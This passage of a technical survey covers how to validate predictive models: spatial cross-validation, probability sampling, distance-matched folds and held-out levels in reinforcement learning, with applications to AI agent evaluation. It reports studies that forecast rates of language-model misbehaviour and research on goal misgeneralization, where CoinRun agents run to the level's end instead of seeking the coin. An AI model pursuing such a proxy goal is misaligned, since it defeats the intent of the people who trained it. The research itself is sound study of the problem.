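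Stock (2025), in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*, created 1,426 datasets by combining synthetic chlorophyll values with the positions of real research cruises in the Baltic Sea, which cover some areas densely and others hardly at all. Because the values were synthetic, the true error over the whole sea was known. Block size mattered most, while the shape of the blocks, the number of folds and the assignment of blocks to folds made little difference. The best blocks overall were the natural subbasins of the sea. For a random forest with a true average error of 49%, the estimate was 33% with ordinary ten-fold cross-validation and 47% with subbasins as blocks. On another measure of error, the subbasin estimate was slightly too high.

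Blocks did not reliably prevent the wrong model from being chosen, however. Of the three models in Stock, a random forest that received coordinates as extra inputs had the largest true error, at 54%. Ten-fold cross-validation estimated its error at 24% and wrongly ranked it best in over 99% of the datasets. Using subbasins as blocks raised the estimate to 37%, but the model still ranked best in more than half of the datasets on one measure of error and more than 80% on the other. A model with direct access to the block's identity, such as a log classifier that receives the name of the software project, may therefore keep some of its unfair advantage under a blocked split.

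To set a block size, an analyst first needs the range of the autocorrelation, which is hard to measure. Roberts and colleagues treat the range in the residuals as a minimum, because a model that has absorbed the dependence makes the range look too short, and they advise examining the raw data as well. *Choosing and diagnosing spatial folds*, a guide to the spatial-splitting package blockCV, warns that ranges measured in the outcome or the predictors are only a first guide and can be too long or too short. In its own example, the fitted ranges of four climate variables run from 972 km to 22,249 km, which is more than half the Earth's circumference. Stock had a similar difficulty with variograms, which plot how the difference between two points grows with the distance between them. The variograms were still rising at 500 km, but plots of the correlation itself levelled off at 200 to 300 km,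 which suggested a workable block size.

Blocks chosen by common practice can be too small even when the range is known. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026), a study of norovirus at 152 sites, uses grid cells about as wide as the range and cites Ploton and colleagues for the choice. By the formula above, every point in a block of that width is within range of the training data around it. This split is better than a random one, but it probably leaves some of the optimism.

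For a satellite image of n by n pixels with range r, *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) derives a required gap wider than the range itself, equal to r multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. The number of effectively independent samples is on the order of n²/r², so an image of a million pixels with a range of 50 pixels contains roughly 400, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Moderate errors in estimating r change that number only moderately.

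A block's suitability depends on more than its size. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next* (2026) reports that generic blocks, formed by an algorithm that grouped nearby points, ranked models misleadingly on one satellite dataset, with a negative rank correlation between cross-validation scores and test scores. Folds shaped like the gaps left by clouds ranked the models much better in later runs, although the two sets of runs were not fully comparable. Even with the cloud-shaped folds, cross-validation errors were a median of 21% below test errors.

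## The case for sampling the target population

Random and blocked splits both divide data that somebody has already collected, often for another purpose. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone who wants to know how accurate a map is should instead check it at randomly chosen places. This gives an unbiased estimate however strongly neighbouring places resemble each other, and it needs no blocks or buffers.

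### Accuracy belongs to a population

A finished map gives a predicted value for each of its N grid cells. Each cell also has a true value, and therefore an error, whether or not anyone has measured it. The map's mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) × sum of (predicted value − true value)² over all N cells

Wadoux and colleagues treat this as a population parameter, a fixed number like the average height of the adults in a town. Finding it exactly would require measuring every cell, so in practice a surveyor measures a sample. The sample is a probability sample if every cell had a nonzero chance of being selected and the surveyor knows that chance for the selected cells. Statisticians call this approach design-based inference because it relies only on the design, which is the rule for selecting cells.

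The simplest design gives every set of n cells the same chance. Averaged over all the sets the surveyor might have drawn, the sample's mean squared error equals the map's. The variance of the estimate is

(1 − n/N) × S²/n

where S² is the variance of the squared errors across the map. Neither result depends on where the large errors are. All the badly predicted cells could lie in one corner or be evenly scattered, and the estimate would be just as unbiased and just as precise. (This is exact for the mean squared error. Its square root, the RMSE, comes out slightly low on average, but with hundreds of test cells the difference is negligible.)

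### Two meanings of independence

Roberts and colleagues want test data that are independent of the training data under a statistical model that treats the values on the map as random, with neighbouring values correlated. In design-based inference the values are fixed and only the choice of test cells is random, so two test cells are independent if drawing one does not change the chance of drawing the other.

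Suppose the squared error is 1 everywhere in the western half of a map and 9 everywhere in the eastern half, so the errors are strongly correlated in space. If test cells are drawn at random from the whole map, the second cell is equally likely to fall in either half, even if the first fell in the east. Each draw therefore has an expected squared error of 5, which is the average for the map.

A test cell may therefore lie next to a training cell. If a tenth of the mapped area is within 5 km of a training cell, about a tenth of the test cells will be too, and map users will rely on the predictions there as much as anywhere else. Excluding these cells would remove some of the easiest predictions from the average. A random draw from the map also meets the condition in Rabinowicz and Rosset's theorem, because the test cells are related to the training data in the same way as the rest of the map.

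This is consistent with the design effect. Ten runs of each of 100 tasks form a cluster sample, which needs wider error bars. If the evaluator instead drew a task separately for each of 1,000 runs from a very long list, few runs would share a task, and the ordinary standard error would be about right.

### The Amazon experiment

Wadoux and colleagues tested their argument on forest biomass in a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 one-kilometre cells, trained a random forest on them with 28 environmental variables, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling designs: a regular grid with a random starting point, simple random locations, and clusters.

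They estimated each model's RMSE in four ways: with a separate random sample of 500 cells, random cross-validation, spatial folds, and buffered leave-one-out cross-validation. For the two spatial methods, they followed Ploton and colleagues' procedure, with an exclusion radius of 350 km, slightly more than the autocorrelation range.

The separate random sample gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and the simple random locations, but too optimistic for the clusters, where every test cell was near training cells but most of the map was not. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic under all three designs, and the buffered method was far too pessimistic. Even for the clustered data, random cross-validation was closer to the truth than either spatial method.

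Geometry explains much of the pessimism. With 500 cells at random locations in a rectangle of this size, the average point on the map is about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffered method tested the model only on cells at least 350 km from any training data. The buffer around a test cell near the middle of the rectangle also removed about a quarter of the area from training.

Roberts and colleagues found the opposite in simulated landscapes, but they measured the true error on other landscapes, whereas Wadoux and colleagues measured it on the map that the training data came from. Each result is sound for its own target, but neither supports a general rule for or against blocks. Wadoux and colleagues tested only two versions of spatial cross-validation, with one radius, which is too little to support their conclusion that nobody should use it to assess a map.

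### Weighting an uneven sample

If a new random sample is out of reach, an analyst can try to correct the old one. de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, a group that includes all four authors of the Amazon study, propose weighting the errors from random cross-validation:

estimated RMSE = √(sum of wᵢeᵢ² / sum of wᵢ)

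Here eᵢ is the error at test point i, and wᵢ is 1 divided by the density of sample points around it. The reasoning is that random cross-validation estimates the error fairly within a densely sampled region, where both the test points and the other locations have training data nearby. The overall average is wrong because that region contains too many of the test points. Weighting makes each region count in proportion to its area.

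The test used maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe, with about 5,000 points per sample and 100 samples from each of five designs. When the points were not clustered, random and weighted cross-validation both came within 10% of the true RMSE for nearly every sample, while blocked cross-validation overestimated it for every sample. Weighting also had a smaller bias than blocking when half the points lay in a fifth of the area.

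In a more extreme design, 90% of the points lay in 10% of the area. Weighting still did better than blocking but left a substantial optimistic bias, especially for soil carbon. Weights that exactly corrected for this design would count each point in the sparse area 81 times as heavily as one in the dense area, so the 5,000 points would give only about as much precision as 620 equally weighted ones.

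The fifth design copied the clusters and gaps in the central African data of Ploton and colleagues. Weighting failed here because weights cannot correct for a region with no sample points. Blocked cross-validation came closest to the truth but was still biased. De Bruin and colleagues note that there is no way to know how large the blocks should be to imitate an unsampled region. They recommend collecting more data there or leaving the region off the map. For samples without such gaps, they recommend random cross-validation if the points are evenly spread and weighting if they are moderately clustered.

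Weighted cross-validation is a rule of thumb because the analyst estimates the sampling density from the data without knowing the true chances of selection. It also lacks the valid confidence intervals that a probability sample provides. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) extends the idea by weighting test cases to match the target area in environmental conditions and distance from training data. This method also requires test cases that cover the full range of intended use.

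### The defenders' reply

Few defenders of spatial cross-validation dispute the theory. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. They agree that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy, but object that such a sample is often unobtainable.

In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) find it hard to imagine anyone ever collecting soil or counting worms at random points across the globe. Existing global datasets combine data from earlier studies, mostly in Europe and North America and often around a few intensively studied sites. Without a probability sample, any estimate of accuracy depends on assumptions about how the data are correlated. Meyer and Pebesma prefer to make those assumptions openly and create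 test situations that resemble the real ones. Wadoux and colleagues reply that surveys of global land cover and biomass have used probability samples and kept costs down by sampling in strata or clusters.

Another reply is that some researchers want to know how a model will do in a region where nobody has collected data. A random sample of the mapped area can't show this if the training data came from the same area. Wadoux and colleagues complain that studies claiming to validate a model, rather than a map, never define what this means. But it can be defined in their own terms by treating regions as the population. An analyst can then draw regions at random and test the model in each one after training it only on others. This is a blocked test with randomly chosen blocks, so the two camps disagree more about which population matters than about statistics.

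### Who can list the tasks?

In agent evaluation, the population consists of tasks, conversations or environments instead of grid cells. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) argue for probability sampling in this setting in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. Drawing such a sample requires a list of the population or a procedure that can generate it.

| Target population | Who could list it | What a random sample cannot settle |
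|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a finished benchmark | Anyone who has the benchmark | Performance on other tasks |
| Levels of a computer-generated game | Anyone who has the generator | Performance in other games |
| Past conversations with a deployed model | The company that runs it | Future use, and conversations it may not read |
| All work that people might give to agents | Nobody | |

OpenAI has tried this with its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew user messages uniformly at random from past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these rates as forecasts and compared them with forecasts from prompts that OpenAI had selected for having previously caused misbehaviour. Among types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor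 of at least 1.5, forecasts from the random sample got the direction of change right 92% of the time, against 54% for the selected prompts. Both sets came from real use, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of how the choice of prompts affects the forecasts. However, the random sample did not clearly beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same.

The population was also narrower than "ChatGPT use". It left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, software that calls the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. And it consisted of past traffic, while the forecasts were about future traffic. For GPT-5.4, the change in traffic over time mattered less than flaws in the simulation, such as unrealistic tool replies. Without those flaws, the largest error would have been a factor of about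 2.5 instead of 21.

Outsiders cannot draw from this list. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat, which contains a million conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. A random sample of about 100,000 conversations predicted OpenAI's real misbehaviour rates to within a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six types of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the others. Although the sample was random, WildChat itself contained little agentic work.

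Even a company with a complete list of its agent's conversations can end up with a biased sample if it grades only those that attract attention. Suppose an agent has had a million conversations, and an automatic filter has flagged 10,000 of them. Reviewers grade 1,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 others, both chosen at random, and find misconduct in 200 of the flagged conversations and 1 of the others. The raw rate is 201 in 2,000, or 10%. But each graded conversation represents 10 conversations if it was flagged and 990 if it was not. The estimated total is therefore 200 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 2,990, a rate of 0.3%. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each result by 1 divided by its chance of selection. It lets evaluators concentrate on suspicious cases without biasing the estimate, provided that every other case also has a known chance of selection.

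If reviewers grade whatever users complain about, each response's chance of being graded is unknown. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response from several language models. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as the rest, then analysed the sample as if it were random. As the sample grew, the confidence intervals narrowed but the bias did not shrink, so the intervals missed the true value increasingly often. With 5% of the responses graded, the correlation between a response's rating and its selection was only 0.029. An identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, whose work they cite, implies that such a sample has about the same expected squared error as a random sample of 63 responses, however many responses the 5% contains.

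### Why a collection of benchmarks is not a sample

Benchmark authors tend to choose tasks that are easy to obtain and grade. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using readily available material. Only 17% used any random sampling, and 7% used random sampling alone.

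Combining many benchmarks does not remove the pattern. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with a US government catalogue of 1,016 occupations. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience".

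Weighting by employment would correct the proportions between fields, but it would give great influence to the few dozen legal examples, whose authors may have chosen them because a program could check the answers. The benchmarks also cover only 56.5% of the branches in the study's classification of work. Some of the remaining branches may be physical work that no software agent would do, but any relevant task in them had no chance of being selected, like the unsampled regions in de Bruin and colleagues' fifth design.

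Evaluators often fill this gap with an assumption. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how to estimate a model's accuracy on a larger "superpopulation" of questions similar to those in a benchmark, with wider confidence intervals than for the benchmark alone. Those intervals account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains, but not for its creators' preference for certain kinds of question, because nobody drew the questions at random from the larger population.

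An evaluator could draw a probability sample of real work without a list of every task by sampling in stages, as survey researchers often do. The evaluator would draw occupations from the government catalogue, then employers within each occupation, then tasks from one week's work at each employer. Only the employers drawn would have to list their tasks. They would also have to let outsiders see the work and pay experts to grade it, which is a large part of why benchmark authors prefer software faults with automatic tests.

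## The case for matching the split to the intended use

Random splits often put test points too close to the training data, and blocks and buffers often put them too far away. Hanna Meyer at the University of Münster, Carles Milà at the Barcelona Institute for Global Health and several colleagues argue that test points should be as far from the training points as the cases the model will be used on. They don't treat independence between test and training data as a goal in itself. If a model will often predict values right next to its training data, many of the test points should be right next to that data too.

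To match the split to the intended use, an analyst has to know where people will use the model, but not the true values there. Matching therefore takes much less work than a probability sample, which needs new measurements. It also differs from setting a block size by the range of the autocorrelation, which doesn't depend on where people will use the model.

### Matching the distances

Milà and colleagues published the first version, nearest-neighbour distance matching (NNDM), in 2022. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted it to cross-validation with a fixed number of folds. Both versions compare two sets of distances: from each place of intended use to the nearest training point, and from each test point to the nearest training point in the same round of cross-validation. For any distance r, let G_use(r) be the share of places of use that have a training point within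 r, and let G_test(r) be the same share for the test points. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr

This is called the Wasserstein distance. If both sets contain the same number of distances, one can calculate it by sorting each set from smallest to largest and averaging the differences between entries of the same rank.

NNDM tests on one point at a time and at first trains on all the others. Where too many test points have close neighbours, it removes training points around them until the curves match. This takes a separate model for every point. With 4,000 strongly clustered points, finding the split and training the models took 4.8 days, against 1.2 minutes for the version with folds, kNNDM. That version works as follows:

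1. Measure the distance from each place of use to the nearest training point, and from each training point to the nearest other training point.
2. Run a statistical test of whether the training points are closer to each other than the places of use are to them. If they are not, use a random split.
3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters by location. Repeat this with up to 100 different numbers of clusters, from the number of folds up to the number of points.
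4. Merge each set of clusters into folds, with neighbouring clusters in different folds.
5. Calculate W for every candidate and keep the split with the smallest value.

Suppose that eight air-quality sensors stand along a road at kilometres 0, 1, 5, 6, 36, 37, 41 and 42, and that a city needs predictions every 6 km from kilometre 3 to kilometre 45. The distances from these eight places to the nearest sensor, in order of size, are 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9 and 15 km. Here are three ways of dividing the sensors into two folds:

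| Split | Distances from test to training sensors (km) | W (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the sensors in each pair | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.75 |
| Keep pairs together, but separate neighbouring pairs | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.25 |
| Keep each group of four together | 30, 30, 31, 31, 35, 35, 36, 36 | 27.25 |

Keeping pairs together gives the best match of the three, but still not a good one. Three of the places lie in the long gap in the middle, 9 or 15 km from any sensor. No two sensors are that far apart, so no split or buffer can reproduce predictions at those distances. An analyst should therefore look at the two curves as well as finding the split with the smallest W, as Linnenbrink and colleagues advise.

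### Tests of the method

Milà (2026), *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, a tutorial for the group's software, applies both methods to measurements from Spain. The 195 temperature stations are spread fairly evenly, so kNNDM returned a random split, and R-squared stayed at about 0.9. For the 124 fine-particle pollution stations, which are concentrated in a few regions, R-squared was 0.34 with random folds and 0.20 with matched ones. The version that tests one station at a time removed only about four of the other 123 stations on average, but R-squared fell from 0.35 to 0.19, which means that a few close neighbours had accounted for nearly half of the apparent skill.

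The Spanish data can't show which score is right, because nobody knows the true pollution between stations. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore used an artificial outcome in their 2024 paper, calculated from climate variables for the whole Iberian Peninsula. They drew 100 training points in five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated this 100 times. kNNDM gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five patterns. Random folds failed for clustered points, and spatial folds mostly overestimated the error. The researchers also scored the splits that kNNDM had rejected, and those with a larger W tended to give worse estimates. W accounted for 60 to 73% of the variation in how far the estimates were off, depending on the measure of accuracy.

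The link was weaker in the second simulation, which used de Bruin and colleagues' European biomass data. W accounted for only 28% of the variation, and kNNDM underestimated the error for the most strongly clustered points. Differences between places other than distance evidently mattered too.

A closer match can also come with a less accurate error estimate. For strongly clustered points in Iberia, two folds matched the distances most closely (the smallest W), but the error estimates were too high, probably because each model trained on only about half of the data. Four or six folds matched the distances less closely but estimated the error better. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend four or five folds in such cases.

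The choice of folds need not affect the predictions. *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) points out that the final model generally trains on all the data, so the predicted map changes only if the analyst also uses the scores to choose predictors or settings.

### The extrapolation continuum

Linnenbrink and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that interpolation and extrapolation, which researchers usually treat as separate cases, are the ends of a continuum. Predicting the value at a place in a large gap between clusters of training points can be as hard as predicting one in a new region, even though the place is inside the sampled area. They measure where a dataset falls on this continuum with the Wasserstein distance between two sets of distances: those from each training point to the nearest other training point,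 and those from each place of use to the nearest training point. For the road, the Wasserstein distance is 4.75 km, since every sensor has another one 1 km away.

Their rerun of the Amazon experiment covered four positions on the continuum, with training points spread at random, missing from some areas, clustered, or confined to a different region from the predictions. They repeated each design 100 times and compared random folds, spatial blocks, kNNDM and a separate random sample of the prediction area.

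kNNDM gave reliable estimates in the first three designs, while random folds and spatial blocks showed the same weaknesses as in the original experiment. In the fourth design, where the model had to predict for a new region, every form of cross-validation was too optimistic, including kNNDM and spatial blocks. This is a serious limitation, because prediction in a new region is the case for which ecologists most often recommend blocks. Holding out part of the sampled region imitates the distance to a new region only in part, and it cannot supply conditions that exist only there.

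Matching distance alone can also leave bias. Brenning and Suesse simulated an outcome whose random variation increased fourfold from west to east. kNNDM removed the bias when the training points were clustered, but not when most of them were at one end of the gradient, because the sample still contained the wrong mix of places that were easy and hard to predict. Weighting the test cases by both distance and environmental conditions left almost no bias in either case.

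Brenning and Suesse then applied these weights to nitrogen dioxide in Germany, where half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, so the stations overrepresent places where prediction is hard. The weighted error estimates were typically 15 to 35% lower than those from the usual methods, which probably made the model look worse than it was, although there were no true values to confirm this. The weighted estimate is also imprecise, because the unequal weights reduced the effective sample size from 503 stations to 63.

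### The area of applicability

If no split can imitate some of the intended uses, an analyst can restrict the claim to the others. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. To find it, they compare the inputs at each new place with the inputs in the training data:

1. Put all predictors on a common scale by subtracting the training average and dividing by the standard deviation.
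2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model, so that differences in irrelevant predictors count for little.
3. Find the distance from the new place to the most similar training point.
4. Divide it by the average distance between training points.

The dissimilarity index is the distance to the nearest training point divided by the average distance between training points. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the index is 2.46/2.29 = 1.07. An index of 0 means the inputs are identical to those of a training point.

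The cut-off depends on the split because the analyst calculates the index for every training point using only neighbours in other folds. These values show how unfamiliar the test cases were during cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values because, in 972 simulations, this made the average error inside the area almost equal to the cross-validation error. The current default, according to Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, is the largest value that is not an outlier, where outliers are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile.

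A score and its area of applicability therefore belong together. Meyer (2026), in *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, gives an example with an artificial outcome and 75 training points in 15 clusters:

| Split | Estimated error | True error inside the area | True error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 921 | 1,365 | 3,960 |
| Whole clusters held out | 2,495 | 3,309 | 10,855 |

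Random folds gave a much lower error estimate, but for a much smaller area. Reporting the estimate of 921 without the area will mislead readers about most of the map. Under both splits, predictions were better inside the area than outside it. But the true error inside it was 48% above the estimate with random folds and 33% above it with whole clusters, so in this single example the estimate was only a rough guide to the true error.

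Schumacher and colleagues had similarly mixed results in a simulation of Europe. With 100 randomly placed training points, the estimated error was 0.05, while the true error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the area of applicability. A small sample can miss rare conditions even if it is random. With clustered points, the estimate of 0.11 matched the true error over the whole map, and the true error inside the area was 0.078.

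The index also doesn't measure how many training points support a prediction. A place near one isolated training point can have the same index as a place near fifty. Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training points within the cut-off distance. In their simulation, predictions tended to be more accurate where this count was higher.

Neither measure can detect a change that leaves the inputs as they were. Meyer and Pebesma's simulated outcomes depended on the predictors in the same way everywhere, which favours the method. In a real region, an unmeasured disease might kill trees in a climate that is well represented in the training data. Likewise, an agent's log may resemble those in the training data even though someone has changed the software behind one of its tools. A high index means only that nobody has tested the model on similar inputs, and its predictions may still be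 good.

### How far apart are two tasks?

For agents, the main difficulty is that researchers have no agreed measure of distance between tasks or environments. They could count the words two task descriptions share, or compare their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. But two similar fault reports may need unrelated repairs, and two tasks from one template may look different yet have the same solution. Even for maps, where distance in kilometres is well defined, Milà describes the version of the method that matches predictor values as experimental.

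An evaluator can at least check a proposed distance measure by removing training tasks within a larger and larger distance of each test task and seeing whether the score falls, as Ploton and colleagues did with their buffers. If the score stays flat, matching the split on that measure is pointless.

Instead of a continuous measure, an evaluator can use the levels at which tasks are grouped. Suppose that a classifier of failing runs is right 90% of the time on new runs of known tasks, 75% on new tasks in known software projects and 60% on new projects. If a company expects these cases to make up 60%, 30% and 10% of its use, its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 = 82.5%. For a company with the opposite mix, 10%, 30% and 60%, it is 67.5%. This applies Brenning and Suesse's weighting idea with a single, coarse description of each case. The calculation assumes that cases at the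 same level are about equally hard for both companies, which might not be true.

Future use may also be unknown. kNNDM requires the prediction area to be known before training, and Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that a large change in the area may call for a new evaluation. A map's prediction area rarely changes, but people often give a general-purpose agent work that its developers did not foresee. Publishing a separate score for each level lets users weight the scores by their own proportions, but it provides no score for kinds of work that nobody has tested.

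### What divides the three positions

The disagreement between the three camps comes down to a few questions, which have different answers in different applications.

A split that is right for claims about one population can be badly wrong for claims about another. Wadoux and colleagues are concerned with one particular map, while Roberts and colleagues are often concerned with places or individuals outside the data. For an agent, the population might be future runs of the same jobs, new jobs in the same environment, or environments that do not exist yet.

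Evaluators can measure how much the score falls at each level of blocking by holding out larger and larger units, as in the elk study. If the score stops falling once whole tasks are held out, it hardly matters whether they split by task or by a coarser unit. If it keeps falling, the result depends heavily on the population the evaluator has in mind.

A held-out task may not be new to an agent built on a language model. Ecologists know which elk wore the trackers, but the agent's developer often doesn't know whether the model saw the task, or its solution, in earlier training. If it did, the test is closer to the training data than the developer can tell from any split of their own data.

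## Reinforcement learning agents: new episodes, new levels, changed conditions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Because these agents act in simulators, researchers can usually create as many new test situations as they want, unlike ecologists, who have to work with the places and animals they have measured. For years, though, most researchers trained an agent on a video game or a simulated robot and then reported its score on the same game or robot.

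### Splitting by random seed

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) explain the weakness of this practice in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. A simulator is a fixed program, and often its only source of chance is the random seed, which determines how an episode starts. An agent trained long enough on one seed can memorise which actions bring reward from that start. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained agents on some seeds and tested them on 100 others. They measured overfitting as the generalization gap in average return, where the return is the total reward in an episode.

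The number of training seeds an agent needs depends on how much the environment changes from seed to seed. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, about ten training seeds were enough for good results on new ones. An agent that threw a ball into a randomly placed box needed about five. But when there were five boxes and the agent was told which one was the target, it still did better on its 100 training seeds than on new ones.

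They also scrambled the rewards to measure how much an agent can memorise. They divided the possible states into three bins and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each bin by a random number between −1 and 1 that stayed fixed for a given seed. With one training seed, an agent balancing a pole on a cart learned the scrambled rewards. With 100 seeds, it could not memorise them all and learned the true reward instead, unless the researchers scrambled every bin.

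A seed split can thus show that an agent has memorised particular starts. It doesn't test how the agent handles changes to features that the program keeps constant, such as the strength of gravity or the reward rule. This doesn't matter if the agent will only be used in the same simulator, because testing on new seeds then matches the intended use exactly.

### A family of environments

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe seeds and physical changes in one framework, the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment by its states, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action changes the state, and the rewards. In the contextual version, everything except the set of actions can also depend on a context c, which stays fixed during an episode.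 The context may be a seed, the number of a level, or a list of parameters such as friction and gravity. The designer of a test chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing:

score on a set = average, over the contexts c in the set, of the expected return in environment c

An agent that acts at random has a generalization gap of zero, so a gap of zero does not prove skill. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by test scores and using the gap as an additional measure.

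All episodes with the same context form a block, so holding out contexts is a blocked split.

### CoinRun and Procgen

The best-known early tests held out whole computer-generated game levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and a collision ends the episode.

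The researchers trained nine agents for 256 million time steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new level in every episode. The researchers ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and a gap between training and test performance was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on new levels. It encountered about two million levels during training, so it played about two million episodes. If the other agents' episodes were about as long, an agent with 4,000 levels played each level about 500 times.

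*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set passed a certain size. The researchers think the mix of easy and hard levels in a large set works as a curriculum.

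The researchers also followed the older practice of giving agents the same levels in the same order in every episode. In most games the agents got through the first several levels and seemed competent. When the researchers put levels in a random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

### What all the levels had in common

The same program generates the training and held-out levels, so both share whatever it never varies. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right. An agent could therefore collect the full reward either by heading for the coin or by running right, and testing it on any number of held-out levels would not reveal which it had learned.

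In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed the program to place the coin at a random reachable spot. Agents trained on the original levels still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than its training reward. In an ordinary failure to generalize, the agent dies or gets stuck.

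To test whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level or just running right, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses actions had thus learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value being near the wall.

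More levels of the same kind do not solve the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as agents needed to close the gap in Procgen. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Without such a baseline, a test in changed conditions can make an agent's goal look closer to the intended one than it is.

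Varying the coin's position during training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get coins placed anywhere. Mazes required more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large region.

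An average over held-out levels can hide whether an agent pursues the coin or the end of the level, even if a few levels distinguish the two. If the coin is randomly placed in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores it loses at most 2% of the available reward, and less in practice because it hits some coins by accident. An evaluator therefore has to find those levels and score them separately, and a training algorithm can look for them too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that favour levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These methods usually picked the distinguishing levels disproportionately often. In a maze with the cheese usually in one corner, they produced agents that went for the cheese even when only 1% of the levels distinguished it from the corner, while sampling levels at random did not. The methods still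 need a level generator that sometimes produces such levels.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the training data could not determine which one the agent would follow, and a test on more mazes with yellow lines could not have shown which one it did follow.

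### Correlations that the agent creates itself

The designers of CoinRun put the coin in a fixed place, but an agent can also create a misleading regularity through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. As training continues, the agent settles on a few routes and observes little else, so patterns that hold only along those routes appear to hold throughout the environment.

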